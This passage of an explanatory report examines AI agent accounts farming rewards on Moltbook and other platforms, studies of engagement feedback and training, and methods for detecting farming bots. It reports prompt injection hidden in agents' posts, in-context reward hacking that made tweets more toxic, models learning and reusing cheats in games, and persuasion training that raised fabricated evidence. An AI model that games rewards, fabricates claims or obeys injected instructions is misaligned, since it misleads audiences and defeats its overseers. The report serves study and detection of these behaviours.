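Their paper explicitly adopts the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The method can predict well, but it doesn't show where a desire came from. An agent told by its operator to make money would write much the same posts as one that had taken up the idea by itself.

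The dates of the first posts are better evidence. On 9 February, 73,750 accounts posted for the first time. Only 14,737 conversational posts appeared that day, so at least 59,013 of the new accounts, or 80%, began with a transactional post. These accounts had not posted before, so they could not have learned from their own rewards that minting paid. Some may have read about it on the site first, but the simplest explanation for tens of thousands of accounts starting to mint on the same day is that operators opened them to mint.

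An agent that discovered minting through its own activity on Moltbook would probably have talked before it started minting. Ayan found 2,580 accounts that followed this pattern, about 1.5% of those that posted, but their operators may have changed the instructions. Most accounts also had little time to discover minting, since Price and colleagues found that the median time between an account's first and last action was 2.48 minutes.

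Accounts that lasted longer usually moved away from minting. Among 2,436 accounts that posted both token commands and conversation over at least a week, 59% shifted towards conversation in the second half of their activity and 19% shifted towards token commands. Ayan suggests operators reconfigured their agents, perhaps because minting had become less rewarding. The shift doesn't rule out reward-seeking, since a profit-seeking agent might also stop minting once a token's supply ran out.

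Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents adapt to votes. They divided each agent's posts into successive windows of, for example, ten posts, and picked out the best-scoring and worst-scoring 30% in each window. Then they measured whether the next window was closer in meaning to the successful posts and further from the failures:

net progress = (change in distance from the failures) − (change in distance from the successes).

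If the average distance from the successes falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the distance from the failures rises from 0.30 to 0.34, net progress is 0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.09. A positive number means the agent has moved towards what earned votes. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the scores within each window, which removes any connection between a post and its votes. The real results centred on zero and were almost indistinguishable from the shuffled ones.

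This is good evidence that agents in general were not chasing karma through what they wrote. It could miss a small group that did, or agents that changed how often they posted but kept to the same subjects. It is also weak evidence about whether agents were chasing tokens. A minting command earns the same whatever its score, so an agent that cared only about tokens would have no reason to respond to votes.

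### How far people directed the agents

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within days of opening. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 agents each, and that anyone could create more with a simple loop. According to Ning Li, a person who held an agent's API key could post in its name. For a time, an exposed database let people post as any agent. Moltbook later added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can give the puzzle to a language model and submit its answer.

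Agents read one another's posts, so strangers can also direct an agent by hiding instructions in a post, an attack known as prompt injection. Ning Li cites research by the Simula Research Laboratory that found such instructions in 2.6% of Moltbook's content. *Spam Patterns on Moltbook*, an account written by an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, describes vague posts about being awake at 3 a.m., one of which linked to a suspicious instruction file. The agent also noticed crypto promotions disguised as advice about tools. These are one agent's anecdotes, and its operator may also have shaped them.

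Ning Li tried to tell from the timing of posts whether a person was directing an agent. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while one that a person prompts by hand should post irregularly. Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give about 1.3.

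Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Ning Li classes 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1.0). None of six subjects that made Moltbook famous, including a mock religion and posts about consciousness, came from a clearly regular account.

But irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is controlling an agent. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that an agent may wake when another account mentions it, retry after a failed request, stop because its owner has closed a laptop, or wake on schedule and decide not to post. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the posts and comments of 100 of the most active agents and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Yet their median intervals were below four minutes, and many were below one minute, a pace a person could hardly keep up.

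Regular timing shows only that software is running on a schedule. This measure would rate a script that mints CLAW every hour as fully autonomous, even though the person who wrote the script made the only decision. Ning Li's data include a group of 156 posts about minting CLAW, and the method rates 64% of the group as autonomous.

Ning Li did not know in advance how any of the agents were operated, and relied mainly on a shutdown to check the method. After the security breach, Moltbook reset every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 88% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Ning Li takes as a sign that people were operating them. Elsewhere, however, Ning Li writes that the agents with regular timing resumed before their owners did. Ning Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the stated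 start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. Price and colleagues recorded 7,899 posts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

The exact shares of autonomous and human-directed agents are therefore unknown. The evidence on ownership is firmer and shows that a fairly small number of people controlled a very large number of accounts.

### Records that would tell instruction from initiative

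Researchers have mostly worked from public posts, which do not show what an operator told an agent to do. To find out why a particular agent began minting, they would need:

- the operator's instructions, including the personality and skill files, with the date of every change;
- everything the model read before its first minting command, including other agents' posts;
- the model's reasoning and the commands it issued;
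- Moltbook's request log, matched against the agent's own, to show whether the post came from the agent, a separate script or a person with its key;
- the record of who linked the wallet and who controlled the tokens.

An agent whose operator told it to mint CLAW every hour is following an order. If the operator told it to earn money, the operator chose the goal and the agent found the method. The most interesting case would be an agent that started minting after reading other agents' posts, with no mention of money or tokens in its instructions. Even then, it might only be copying the most common kind of post on the site.

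An experiment could separate copying from reward-seeking. Researchers could run identical agents on two private copies of Moltbook, both full of minting commands, with an indexer that credits tokens on one copy and rejects every command on the other. The agents would need to see their balances. If they minted equally often on both copies, they would be imitating what they had read. If they stopped minting only where the commands earned nothing, the tokens would be influencing their behavior.

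## What engagement feedback does to a model's behaviour

Few of the accounts that minted on Moltbook can have learned to do so from their own rewards, but engagement can still shape what a model writes in three ways. The first is selection, in which the operator keeps the prompts whose posts score well. The second is revision, in which the model reads its earlier posts' scores and changes how it writes the next ones. The third is training, in which somebody uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

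| | What goes in | What changes | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The operator's figures for each prompt | The list of prompts | A new list |
| Revision | Past posts and their scores, as text for the model to read | The model's next posts | Deleting the history |
| Training | Many posts, each with a score or marked as a winner or loser | The model's weights | Returning to the old weights |

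Good evidence of selection comes from real farming accounts, such as those of TikTok operators who kept making variations on clips that had done well. The evidence of revision in live accounts comes from Moltbook and is mixed. The evidence on training comes from laboratories and from Meta's advertising business. An outsider would struggle to tell selection, revision and training apart, because all three shift posts towards what gets views.

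### Selection by the operator

Selection can make an account's posts worse while the model stays exactly the same. Suppose 5% of an operator's prompts produce misleading posts, and these draw 1.5 times as many views as the honest ones. Each week the operator divides the next week's posts among the prompts in proportion to their views. After n weeks, the misleading share is

0.05 × 1.5ⁿ / (0.05 × 1.5ⁿ + 0.95).

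In this invented example, that comes to 29% after five weeks and 75% after ten. The operator doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone, or even read the posts.

### Revision from past scores

An agent can make similar adjustments by itself if its context, the text the model reads before it writes, includes its past results. Pan and colleagues studied this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In-context reward hacking is when a model pursues an objective during use, without further training, in a way that causes harmful side effects. In their experiment, an agent rewrote tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic.

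The harm can build up because each rewrite starts from the last one. A request to make a mild tweet more engaging may produce a slightly sharper one, and repeating the request may sharpen it further. A test of a single rewrite would show only the first of these changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent whose actions alter what it reads next gets continual chances to exploit a minor flaw in its goal.

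An agent that judged by the engagement on its own posts might not always become more toxic, though. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network of AI agents and found that toxic accounts drew somewhat more engagement than others, by a fifth of a standard deviation. But 80% of the toxic accounts got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, so they would have had a reason to become milder if they had compared their own posts. The other 20% got far more engagement on their toxic posts and would have had a reason to become more toxic.

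Giving a model engagement feedback takes little work. In *Amplifying Your Social Media Presence*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that show a model popular and unpopular posts and ask it to revise a draft so that people share it more. Other prompts add posts that the author's followers have reposted. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built a simulated social network where agents that market products see the votes their own posts received in the previous round and the 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts, and keep their last five rounds in context. Ye and Steinhardt used the network to study how agents report one another's misconduct, but hiding the scores from half of the agents would make it a test of how scores affect the way agents revise their posts.

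Newer models can learn to exploit a flaw from experience in their context, at least in games. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of text games that could be won by cheating. They often needed several games, with wins and losses, to discover the cheat, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this set-up. Models would probably learn more slowly on social media, because luck affects a post's views much more than it affects whether a reliable cheat wins a game.

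Two studies of live agents on Moltbook reach opposite conclusions about whether agents respond to votes. Li and colleagues found that agents' posts did not become more like their upvoted ones in meaning or wording, and that the agents that posted most changed least. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MoltNet* that agents respond strongly to votes.

Feng and colleagues located each agent's most-upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came afterwards. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% in the middle of the ranking. Part of that fall may be arithmetic, because agents with more karma presumably posted more. If an agent writes n posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, the average share that comes afterwards is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 33% for three posts and 49.5% for a hundred. Chance alone doesn't explain the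 60%, which could arise if votes were easiest to collect in Moltbook's first days.

Feng and colleagues' second test covered 9,214 agents that had a written persona description. For 71% of them, posts resembled the persona less after the most-upvoted post than before it, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But in the same dataset, similarity declined over agents' first week regardless of votes. Token commands, which don't resemble any persona, make up 57.2% of the dataset's posts, and the researchers don't mention excluding them from this test. If they were included, an agent whose most-upvoted post came in early February and that started posting minting commands on the 9th would count as having drifted after a reward.

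Li and colleagues' test is more convincing because it measured how far agents' posts moved towards what voters had liked and compared the result with shuffled scores. But it doesn't show that agents would ignore votes if they saw them. A Moltbook agent can revise its posts in response to old scores only if its software puts them in its context, and many agents may never have seen them.

### Training on a simulated audience

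El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model's weights change to suit an audience. The title is their name for giving up good behaviour to succeed in competition. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about news articles.

In the social media task, the model read an article and wrote two posts, writing out its reasoning before each. Its instructions were to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. Twenty simulated users then read both posts, wrote down their thoughts and liked one. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty users, following short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

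El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing post and trains the model to reproduce the winner and the reasoning behind it. It minimises

L = −log π(winning post | article),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the text. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 users thought of the two posts:

L = −log π(winning post | article) − Σ log π(thoughts of user i | article, both posts).

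Both methods used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. One training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, which a small farming operation could afford.

The study's best-known figures are for Qwen after text feedback. Engagement rose 7.5%, disinformation 188.6% and the promotion of harmful behaviour 16.3%. The engagement figure means the trained model won 57.5% of its contests against the original, where 50% would be an even split. The table gives the rates behind these percentages and the results for the other combinations.

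| Model and method | Contests won against the original | Posts with disinformation, before and after | Posts promoting harmful behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

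In the 1,024 test posts, Qwen's disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49 after training, and its promotion of harmful behaviour rose from about 16 to 19. Llama's disinformation fell under both training methods. But Llama produced more disinformation before training than Qwen did after it, so an operator's choice of model could matter more than the training.

### How reliable the misconduct figures are

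El and Zou used GPT-4o to classify which posts counted as misconduct, running it three times on each set of posts and averaging the results. For the original Qwen, the rate of harmful behaviour ranged from 1.37% to 1.95% across the three runs. That range is wider than the increase after training, so the 16.3% figure is very weak evidence of a change. The disinformation rates varied much less, from 1.56% to 1.76% before text feedback and from 4.69% to 4.89% after it.

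The judge tested for disinformation by checking only for numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the article, so a false story without any numbers would pass. One post that failed put the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, at 80, when the article reported at least 78. That error is worth catching, but most people would not call it disinformation.

El and Zou also labelled some posts by hand. The judge agreed with them about disinformation on 18 of 20 posts from the social media task, but it flagged one of the ten posts they considered clean. A 10% false-alarm rate can't be typical, because the judge would then have flagged about 100 of the original Qwen's posts, and it flagged only 17. But even a 1% rate would account for ten of those 17. For harmful behaviour, the judge missed four of the ten posts El and Zou had identified.

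The increase in Qwen's disinformation is also larger than the audience's preferences can easily explain. Qwen wrote two drafts for each article, and the winner became a training example. Even if drafts with an invented number always beat clean ones, the winners could contain invented numbers at most twice as often as the drafts did, which for Qwen is 2 × 1.66%, or about 3.3%. A model that copied the winners perfectly would not exceed that rate, but rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate to 3.97% and text feedback raised it to 4.79%.

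Training must therefore have done more than copy the audience's choices, unless the starting rate was unusually low by chance. It may have taught Qwen a vivid style that invites specific numbers, or made it less likely to keep to the source. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen drafts, which would have shown how much of the increase came from the audience.

A repeat of the experiment used a second audience, whose members had an age, sex, income, education level and place of residence but no biography. The trained models again won most of their contests. Averaged over both models and both methods, disinformation rose only 9.2% on this task, compared with 71.1% for the first audience. Promotion of harmful behaviour fell 5.7%. However, Qwen with text feedback still produced 77.4% more disinformation.

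The repeat also shows roughly how much chance affects the results. The original models had not learned from either audience, so their rates should have been about the same in both experiments. But Qwen's disinformation rate was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other, while Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Qwen's gap is a third of its increase after text feedback. Llama's gap is almost as large as its decline after text feedback, so the training may not have made Llama any more accurate.

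A simulated audience may also reward made-up claims more than real people would. The simulated users saw two posts but not the article, so they couldn't check the numbers. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish a fabrication. The simulated users also had to like one of the posts and couldn't scroll past both, as real users can.

Real people judged the trained Llama's output only in the sales task, where they chose its product descriptions 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. This closely matches the simulated result and is good evidence that training on simulated customers can produce text that people prefer, but it doesn't show that people prefer posts with invented numbers.

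El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's API, and it gained less on the social media task. It won 51.7% of its contests after rejection fine-tuning and 49% after text feedback. OpenAI allowed them to train it on the sales and social media tasks but not on the election task.

### Reinforcement learning

El and Zou trained their models on one set of contests. Reinforcement learning instead repeats a cycle: the model writes text, the text is scored, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models* to train Google's small Gemma-2B model on a simulated network.

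Their simulated users don't read. Each has an opinion between 0 and 1, and a sentiment classifier, a separate program, gives each post a value on the same scale. A user who sees the post engages with it if the two numbers differ by no more than 0.2. The user's followers then see the post, and so on until nobody new engages. The reward is

R = √(readability × number of engaged users).

Suppose the author has four followers with opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and none of them has followers of their own. A cheerful post with a value of 0.9 reaches only the follower at 0.8, while a gloomy post with a value of 0.2 reaches the other three. The simulation also counts the author as engaged. If both posts have a readability score of 9, the cheerful one earns √(9 × 2), or about 4.2, and the gloomy one earns √(9 × 4), or 6.

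Gemma usually learned to match its audience. At first it tended to write positive posts, but it learned to write negative ones when most opinions in the network were negative. It learned faster from a central position in the network than from a small, isolated community. Coppolillo and colleagues found similar results on networks of real X users from the debates over Brexit and Italy's 2016 constitutional referendum, although the engagement was still simulated.

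The reward did not depend on whether a post was true, so the experiment can't show whether engagement favours falsehood. It did find that a model will give up its usual tone when a different tone is rewarded more. The readability term is also a questionable proxy, because it gives harder text a higher reward. It uses the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade needed to understand a text.

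*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on fabrication. Its models played the prosecutor in cases from London's Old Bailey court, and another model played the juror. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so a claim with no basis in it counted as a fabrication. The reward depended almost entirely on how much the prosecutor raised the juror's estimate of the chance of conviction.

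When the juror started at 10%, the original Qwen3-4B raised the juror's estimate by 49 percentage points on average. After 100 steps of training, it raised the estimate by 86 points, to 96%, and fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Training against a juror who started at 50% led to less fabrication, which suggests that models learn to fabricate more when their audience is harder to persuade. The trained models also fabricated more in two tasks they had not been trained on, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

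Some of these fabrications were probably not deliberate. As training went on, the invented claims became more obvious, yet the models grew worse at recognising them, even when Wei and colleagues asked about them outside the argument. Logical argument also tended to accompany large changes in the juror's belief. A model could thus have won more cases by arguing better, but the reward did not favour this over inventing evidence. A penalty for misconduct, combined with guidance on acceptable methods and a few honest examples, gave a better balance between persuasion and honesty.

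Persuading a juror is different from collecting likes, and this audience was also simulated. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and counted the fabrications. If it can't detect some kinds of fabrication, training would favour those kinds, and the true number would be higher than the reported one.

### Training on real clicks

Meta used clicks from real Facebook users to train AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). The researchers collected pairs of past Facebook ads that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which version got more clicks per view. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write text that the reward model scored highly.

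From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view. The main outcomes were clicks, views and the number of ads and variations, which don't show whether the text became less accurate. During training, the model tended to write ads that were too long, so Jiang and colleagues added a penalty for length.

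The advertisers could edit or reject every suggestion, and they had a business reputation to protect. Someone who farms engagement with a hundred disposable accounts has less reason to discard a misleading post that gets clicks.

A good simulator of user reactions could let a company train a model without waiting for real people to respond to each draft. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, built one from the records of 2.5 million users of a Chinese short-video platform. It uses a person's history to predict whether they will like, share or dislike a video and what they might comment. The team used its predicted ratings to train a small model that chooses items to recommend. That model doesn't write posts, but the same kind of simulator could score drafts of them.

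Farmers don't have records like these, but they can use their own results. A hundred accounts that each post once a day produce 1,000 scored posts in ten days, which is about the number of articles El and Zou used for training. The scores would be harder to learn from than Meta's, because the posts would also differ in subject, timing and luck, whereas Meta could compare ads that differed only in their text.

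## Telling farming accounts from legitimate ones

A platform that pays for posts sees only the account and what it publishes, not whether the operator may be using an ordinary chatbot or a model trained on earlier clicks. The platform can ask whether a model wrote the text, whether software runs the account, or whether the account exists mainly to collect rewards. Only the last of these is farming, and an account that fits one of these descriptions often doesn't fit the others.

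| Invented example | Generated text? | Automated account? | Farming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer who has a chatbot correct her English | Yes | No | No |
| A public service that posts earthquake warnings from a template | No | Yes | No |
| A person who replies by hand all day to members of a payout group | No | No | Yes |
| A script that publishes model-written posts on a hundred paid accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

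Most published detectors are designed to detect generated text or automation, which researchers can label with some confidence. Farming is harder to label because it depends on the operator's purpose, which nobody can observe directly. Even a perfect automation detector would flag the earthquake service and miss the payout group.

### The text of a post

Language models tend to produce likely words, and text detectors look for this. GLTR, a tool from 2019, checks how highly a language model would have ranked each word in a text. Fast-DetectGPT, from 2024, compares each word with alternatives a model might have put in its place. If the actual words are consistently more probable than the alternatives, a model probably wrote the text.

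Social media posts are often too short for a detector to identify generated text well. Suppose a detector scores each word, the words in generated text average 0.2 standard deviations higher than a person's, and each word counts as separate evidence. Over n words, the gap between the two groups is 0.2 × √n standard deviations. For a post of 20 words the gap is 0.9, and a cut-off halfway between the groups misclassifies about 33% of posts. For 500 words the gap is 4.5, and the error falls to about 1%. A detector can reach 500 words by combining 25 posts from one account, but posts by the same author resemble one another, so the real gain would be smaller.

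A platform can also use a large language model to judge posts directly. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) warns that checking every post with a large reasoning model is often too slow and expensive, and describes platforms that save such models for difficult cases. Cheap models have weakened the cost objection. At the token prices given earlier, a model could read each of X's roughly 350 million daily posts with 500 tokens of instructions and return a short verdict for about $31,500 a day. If it reasoned for 1,000 tokens before each verdict, the daily cost would be about $240,000. A reward scheme would spend much less, because it only has to check the accounts it pays.

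Low accuracy is the larger problem. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) tested whether language models could pick out the bots in TwiBot-20, a standard collection of Twitter accounts. The small version of Llama 3.1 was right 51% of the time, and 46% when given four examples. The 70-billion-parameter version was right 56% of the time. It was usually right when it called an account a bot, but it found only 23% of the bots. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

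Even a perfect text detector would answer the wrong question for a payer. It would flag the programmer who has her English corrected, and it could not tell her from a farmer who uses the same chatbot. (The company that supplies the chatbot sees the requests as well as the answers, but the platform does not.)

### Profiles, timing and coordination

A platform can easily examine an account's profile and habits because it already has the data. In *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues studied such data on bots that reply to strangers on X. For 30 days in March 2024, they posted short requests containing words that attract these bots, such as "metamask", the name of a crypto wallet. They received 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts. Most of the accounts offered fake customer support, sold illicit products or promised gifts, while 247 offered services that the researchers considered legitimate,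 such as logo design and essay writing. The people running the malicious accounts were looking for victims rather than platform rewards, but an operator who farms rewards with many accounts is likely to leave similar traces.

Account age was a useful but imprecise signal. About 49% of the malicious accounts had opened in the two months before the study, but so had 29% of the legitimate ones. A rule against new accounts would therefore have excluded many honest freelancers.

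Reply timing helped identify scam accounts that promised gifts, but not those that posed as support. More than 75% of the gift accounts had at some point posted five replies in a row with no more than 15 seconds between them, which few people could do. More than 80% of the fake support accounts left gaps of five minutes or longer, a pace a person could easily manage.

Comparing accounts with one another gave much clearer evidence. The fake support accounts directed people to 356 different contacts, such as email addresses. Of these, 194 were each promoted by at least two accounts, and 20 were each promoted by at least ten. No two legitimate accounts shared any of their 121 contacts.

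Similar wording was less helpful for telling the accounts apart. Within each type of scam, the replies used different words but, by the researchers' measure, meant nearly the same thing. However, the legitimate accounts' replies also scored above 0.90 for similarity of meaning, presumably because they all answered the same few requests.

Akhtar and colleagues then trained 15 detectors on these data. They scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious accounts that are flagged). The best detector scored 0.88. It still scored 0.85 without the text of the replies, but only 0.67 without the type of contact and the device as well.

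Coordination is harder to look for than age or timing. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a platform can't compare every pair in detail and has to start with things that are easy to match, such as a shared address. Outsiders usually lack the data to do even that. Looking for coordination also misses an operator with a single account, and it may flag fans of the same singer who all post at once.

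Detecting fake accounts by their links to one another may be getting less effective too. Cyabra, a company that contributed to the StratCom study by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, compared fake accounts from 2018–2023 with newer ones. The older accounts mostly interacted with one another and formed a dense cluster, while the newer ones had many more links to real users. Cyabra sells this kind of analysis and relied on its own analysts to confirm the result, so its comparison is weaker evidence than an independent one would be.

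### Where the payments go

Payment records are the most direct evidence of farming, because an operator with a hundred accounts eventually has to collect the money from all of them. A platform that pays by bank transfer can check whether many supposedly separate users share the same bank account.

Outsiders can make a similar check on Farcaster, the social network with the token rewards discussed earlier, because its payments are public. But they need records of past links between accounts and wallets, since anyone who checks only current links will miss payments to wallets that users have disconnected. Yang and colleagues found that users had disconnected 38% of the 1.28 million wallets they had once linked.

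Even investigators with professional tools lose track of money when it passes through a company that pools its customers' funds. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues made ten crypto payments to sellers of fake engagement, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could trace only four of them to the sellers. The other six went through payment services that mixed them with other people's money. The successful traces showed that one seller's address had received about $265,000 in 26 months.

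Accounts that share a payee can also be legitimate. A talent agency may collect money for dozens of creators, and a family may have only one bank account. On Farcaster, some artists lost their DEGEN rewards for a season, and a community member who defended them conceded that artists who regularly tip one another look like a farming ring from the outside.

Payers can use one suspicious case to decide where to look next. Talent, which rewards people for submitting software projects, explains in *Keeping Rewards Campaigns Fair* that when it finds a clear farming pattern in one project, it reviews everything else by the same creator. Like X, it keeps the details of its detection secret, so an honest creator has to appeal without knowing the evidence.

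| Evidence | What the payer examines | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The wording of posts | A small charge per post | Short posts, and honest people who write with a model |
| Profile and timing | Age, biography, followers, gaps between posts | Little, since the platform has the data | Newcomers, and honest accounts that post on a schedule |
| Coordination | Contacts, wording and targets that accounts share | Comparing very many accounts | Single accounts, and groups of friends or fans |
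| Payments | Bank accounts, wallets and transfers | Identity checks and help from payment companies | Agencies, pooled funds, and income from sponsors |

### How TRACE-Bot works

Many recent detectors combine several kinds of evidence. TRACE-Bot, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, introduced in April 2026, looks for accounts run with a language model. It works as follows:

1. It collects an account's profile, its posts and the order in which it published them.
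2. It turns the account's history into a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply.
3. It compresses the string with zlib, a common compression program, and records the compressed length and the ratio of compressed to original size.
4. It runs Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR on every post. For each tool it records the account's average score, the spread, the highest and lowest scores, and the share of posts above a threshold.
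5. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, converts the words in the profile, such as the name and biography, into a list of numbers. A small neural network does the same for the numerical data, including the results of steps 3 and 4.
6. A final network reads both lists and estimates the probability that the account is a bot.

Compression is useful in step 3 because it measures repetition. Suppose an account always publishes one original post and then two replies. Its history reads OPPOPPOPP and so on, and zlib can store 300 letters of this in fewer than 20 bytes, since it only has to record the pattern and how long it continues. If the account chose among the three actions at random, each letter would carry log₂3, or about 1.58, bits of information, so no program could on average store the 300 letters in fewer than about 59 bytes. The ratio would be below 0.07 for the first account and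 at least about 0.2 for the second. (Wang and colleagues write that repetitive accounts tend to have higher ratios, but by their own definition the ratios are lower.)

A person who only reposts also produces a very compressible string. The letters record the order of the actions but not the time between them, so an account that posts every 15 seconds looks the same as one that posts once a week.

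TRACE-Bot may also have partly learned how many posts each group had in the dataset, because longer strings usually have longer compressed versions. One of the two datasets had about 191 posts per person and 131 per bot, and the other had 130 and 68.

The first dataset, Fox8-23, contains 1,140 bots from X and 1,140 genuine users. The bots appear to be the AI-run network of 1,140 accounts mentioned at the start. The second, BotSim-24, has 1,000 genuine users and 1,906 bots that other researchers created in a simulation. TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.46% of the test accounts in Fox8-23 and 97.50% in BotSim-24, ahead of all 11 earlier detectors in the comparison.

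Wang and colleagues also tested TRACE-Bot with some of its evidence removed. The table gives its accuracy and the number of genuine users it wrongly flagged, with that number calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Evidence used | Fox8-23: accuracy | Fox8-23: people flagged, of 228 | BotSim-24: accuracy | BotSim-24: people flagged, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.5% | 4 | 97.5% | 9 |
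| Profile only | 98.5% | 5 | 99.0% | 2 |
| Order of actions only | 88.2% | 13 | 55.0% | About 50 |
| Scores for generated text only | 82.2% | 58 | 79.5% | 41 |

The profile alone did as well as the whole system on Fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24. The compressed history was fairly informative on Fox8-23, which comes from a real network, but close to useless on BotSim-24, which is simulated. Using the text scores alone would have wrongly flagged a quarter of the genuine users in Fox8-23, so Wang and colleagues were sensible to treat them only as supporting evidence.

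### How far to trust the scores

The profile's success on Fox8-23 may come from the date each account opened, which is included in the profile data. The genuine users come from four older collections, the latest from 2019, so any account in the dataset that opened after 2019 must be a bot. A detector could therefore do very well by learning to label recent accounts as bots, but it would then fail on a platform where honest people join every day. Repeating the test without the opening date would show how much the date contributed.

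Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, advise caution about bot detectors with reported accuracies above 98%. They surveyed 215 papers and warn that scores can be too high when the training and test accounts overlap in time or belong to the same groups. If two bots repost the same accounts or become active at the same moment, a detector trained on one will easily recognise the other, but it may have learned little that applies to bots outside their network.

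This objection applies to TRACE-Bot's test. Wang and colleagues divided the accounts at random, using 60% for training, 20% for adjusting the system and 20% for testing. If the Fox8-23 bots belong to one network, members of that network were in all three groups. A harder test would be to train the detector on some networks and try it on others.

Akhtar and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and their best detector did much worse. After training on accounts that promised gifts, it found only 24% of the fake support accounts. When they added 1% of the fake support accounts (probably about a dozen) to the training data, it found 73%. A platform that quickly labels a few examples of each new scheme may therefore recover much of the lost accuracy, though it will already have paid some of the farmers who used the scheme first.

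Detectors have failed on new kinds of bots before. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) describes 2017 research in which earlier classifiers did far worse on spam accounts designed to look human. In TRACE-Bot's comparison, an older detector called LMBot correctly classified about 90% of the accounts in Fox8-23 but only 49% of those in BotSim-24. A fixed dataset also does not test how a detector performs when operators deliberately try to deceive it.

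### How much the platforms remove

Platforms know much more about their accounts than researchers do, so their own detection might work better than the published systems. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran one of the few independent checks of this detection, the purchased-engagement test that supplied the removal rates for X and TikTok given earlier. In late 2025 they received more than 100,000 likes, comments, shares, views and follows from 30,011 accounts. They then counted the accounts that disappeared and checked how much of the engagement remained.

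| Platform | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement still there after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from about 13% in 2024. Without VKontakte, the average was 43%.

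The last column matters more for a reward scheme, because if a platform pays according to likes and doesn't subtract those from deleted accounts, the farmer still profits from them. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments, and Bluesky left everything.

User reports did not help much. After five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts. Facebook removed nearly a quarter of these within five days, while X removed 2.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to X because it had already removed most of the accounts, and those that remained were probably the hardest to recognise. TikTok removed the fake activity from a sample of posts the researchers sent it, but left similar activity on the others.

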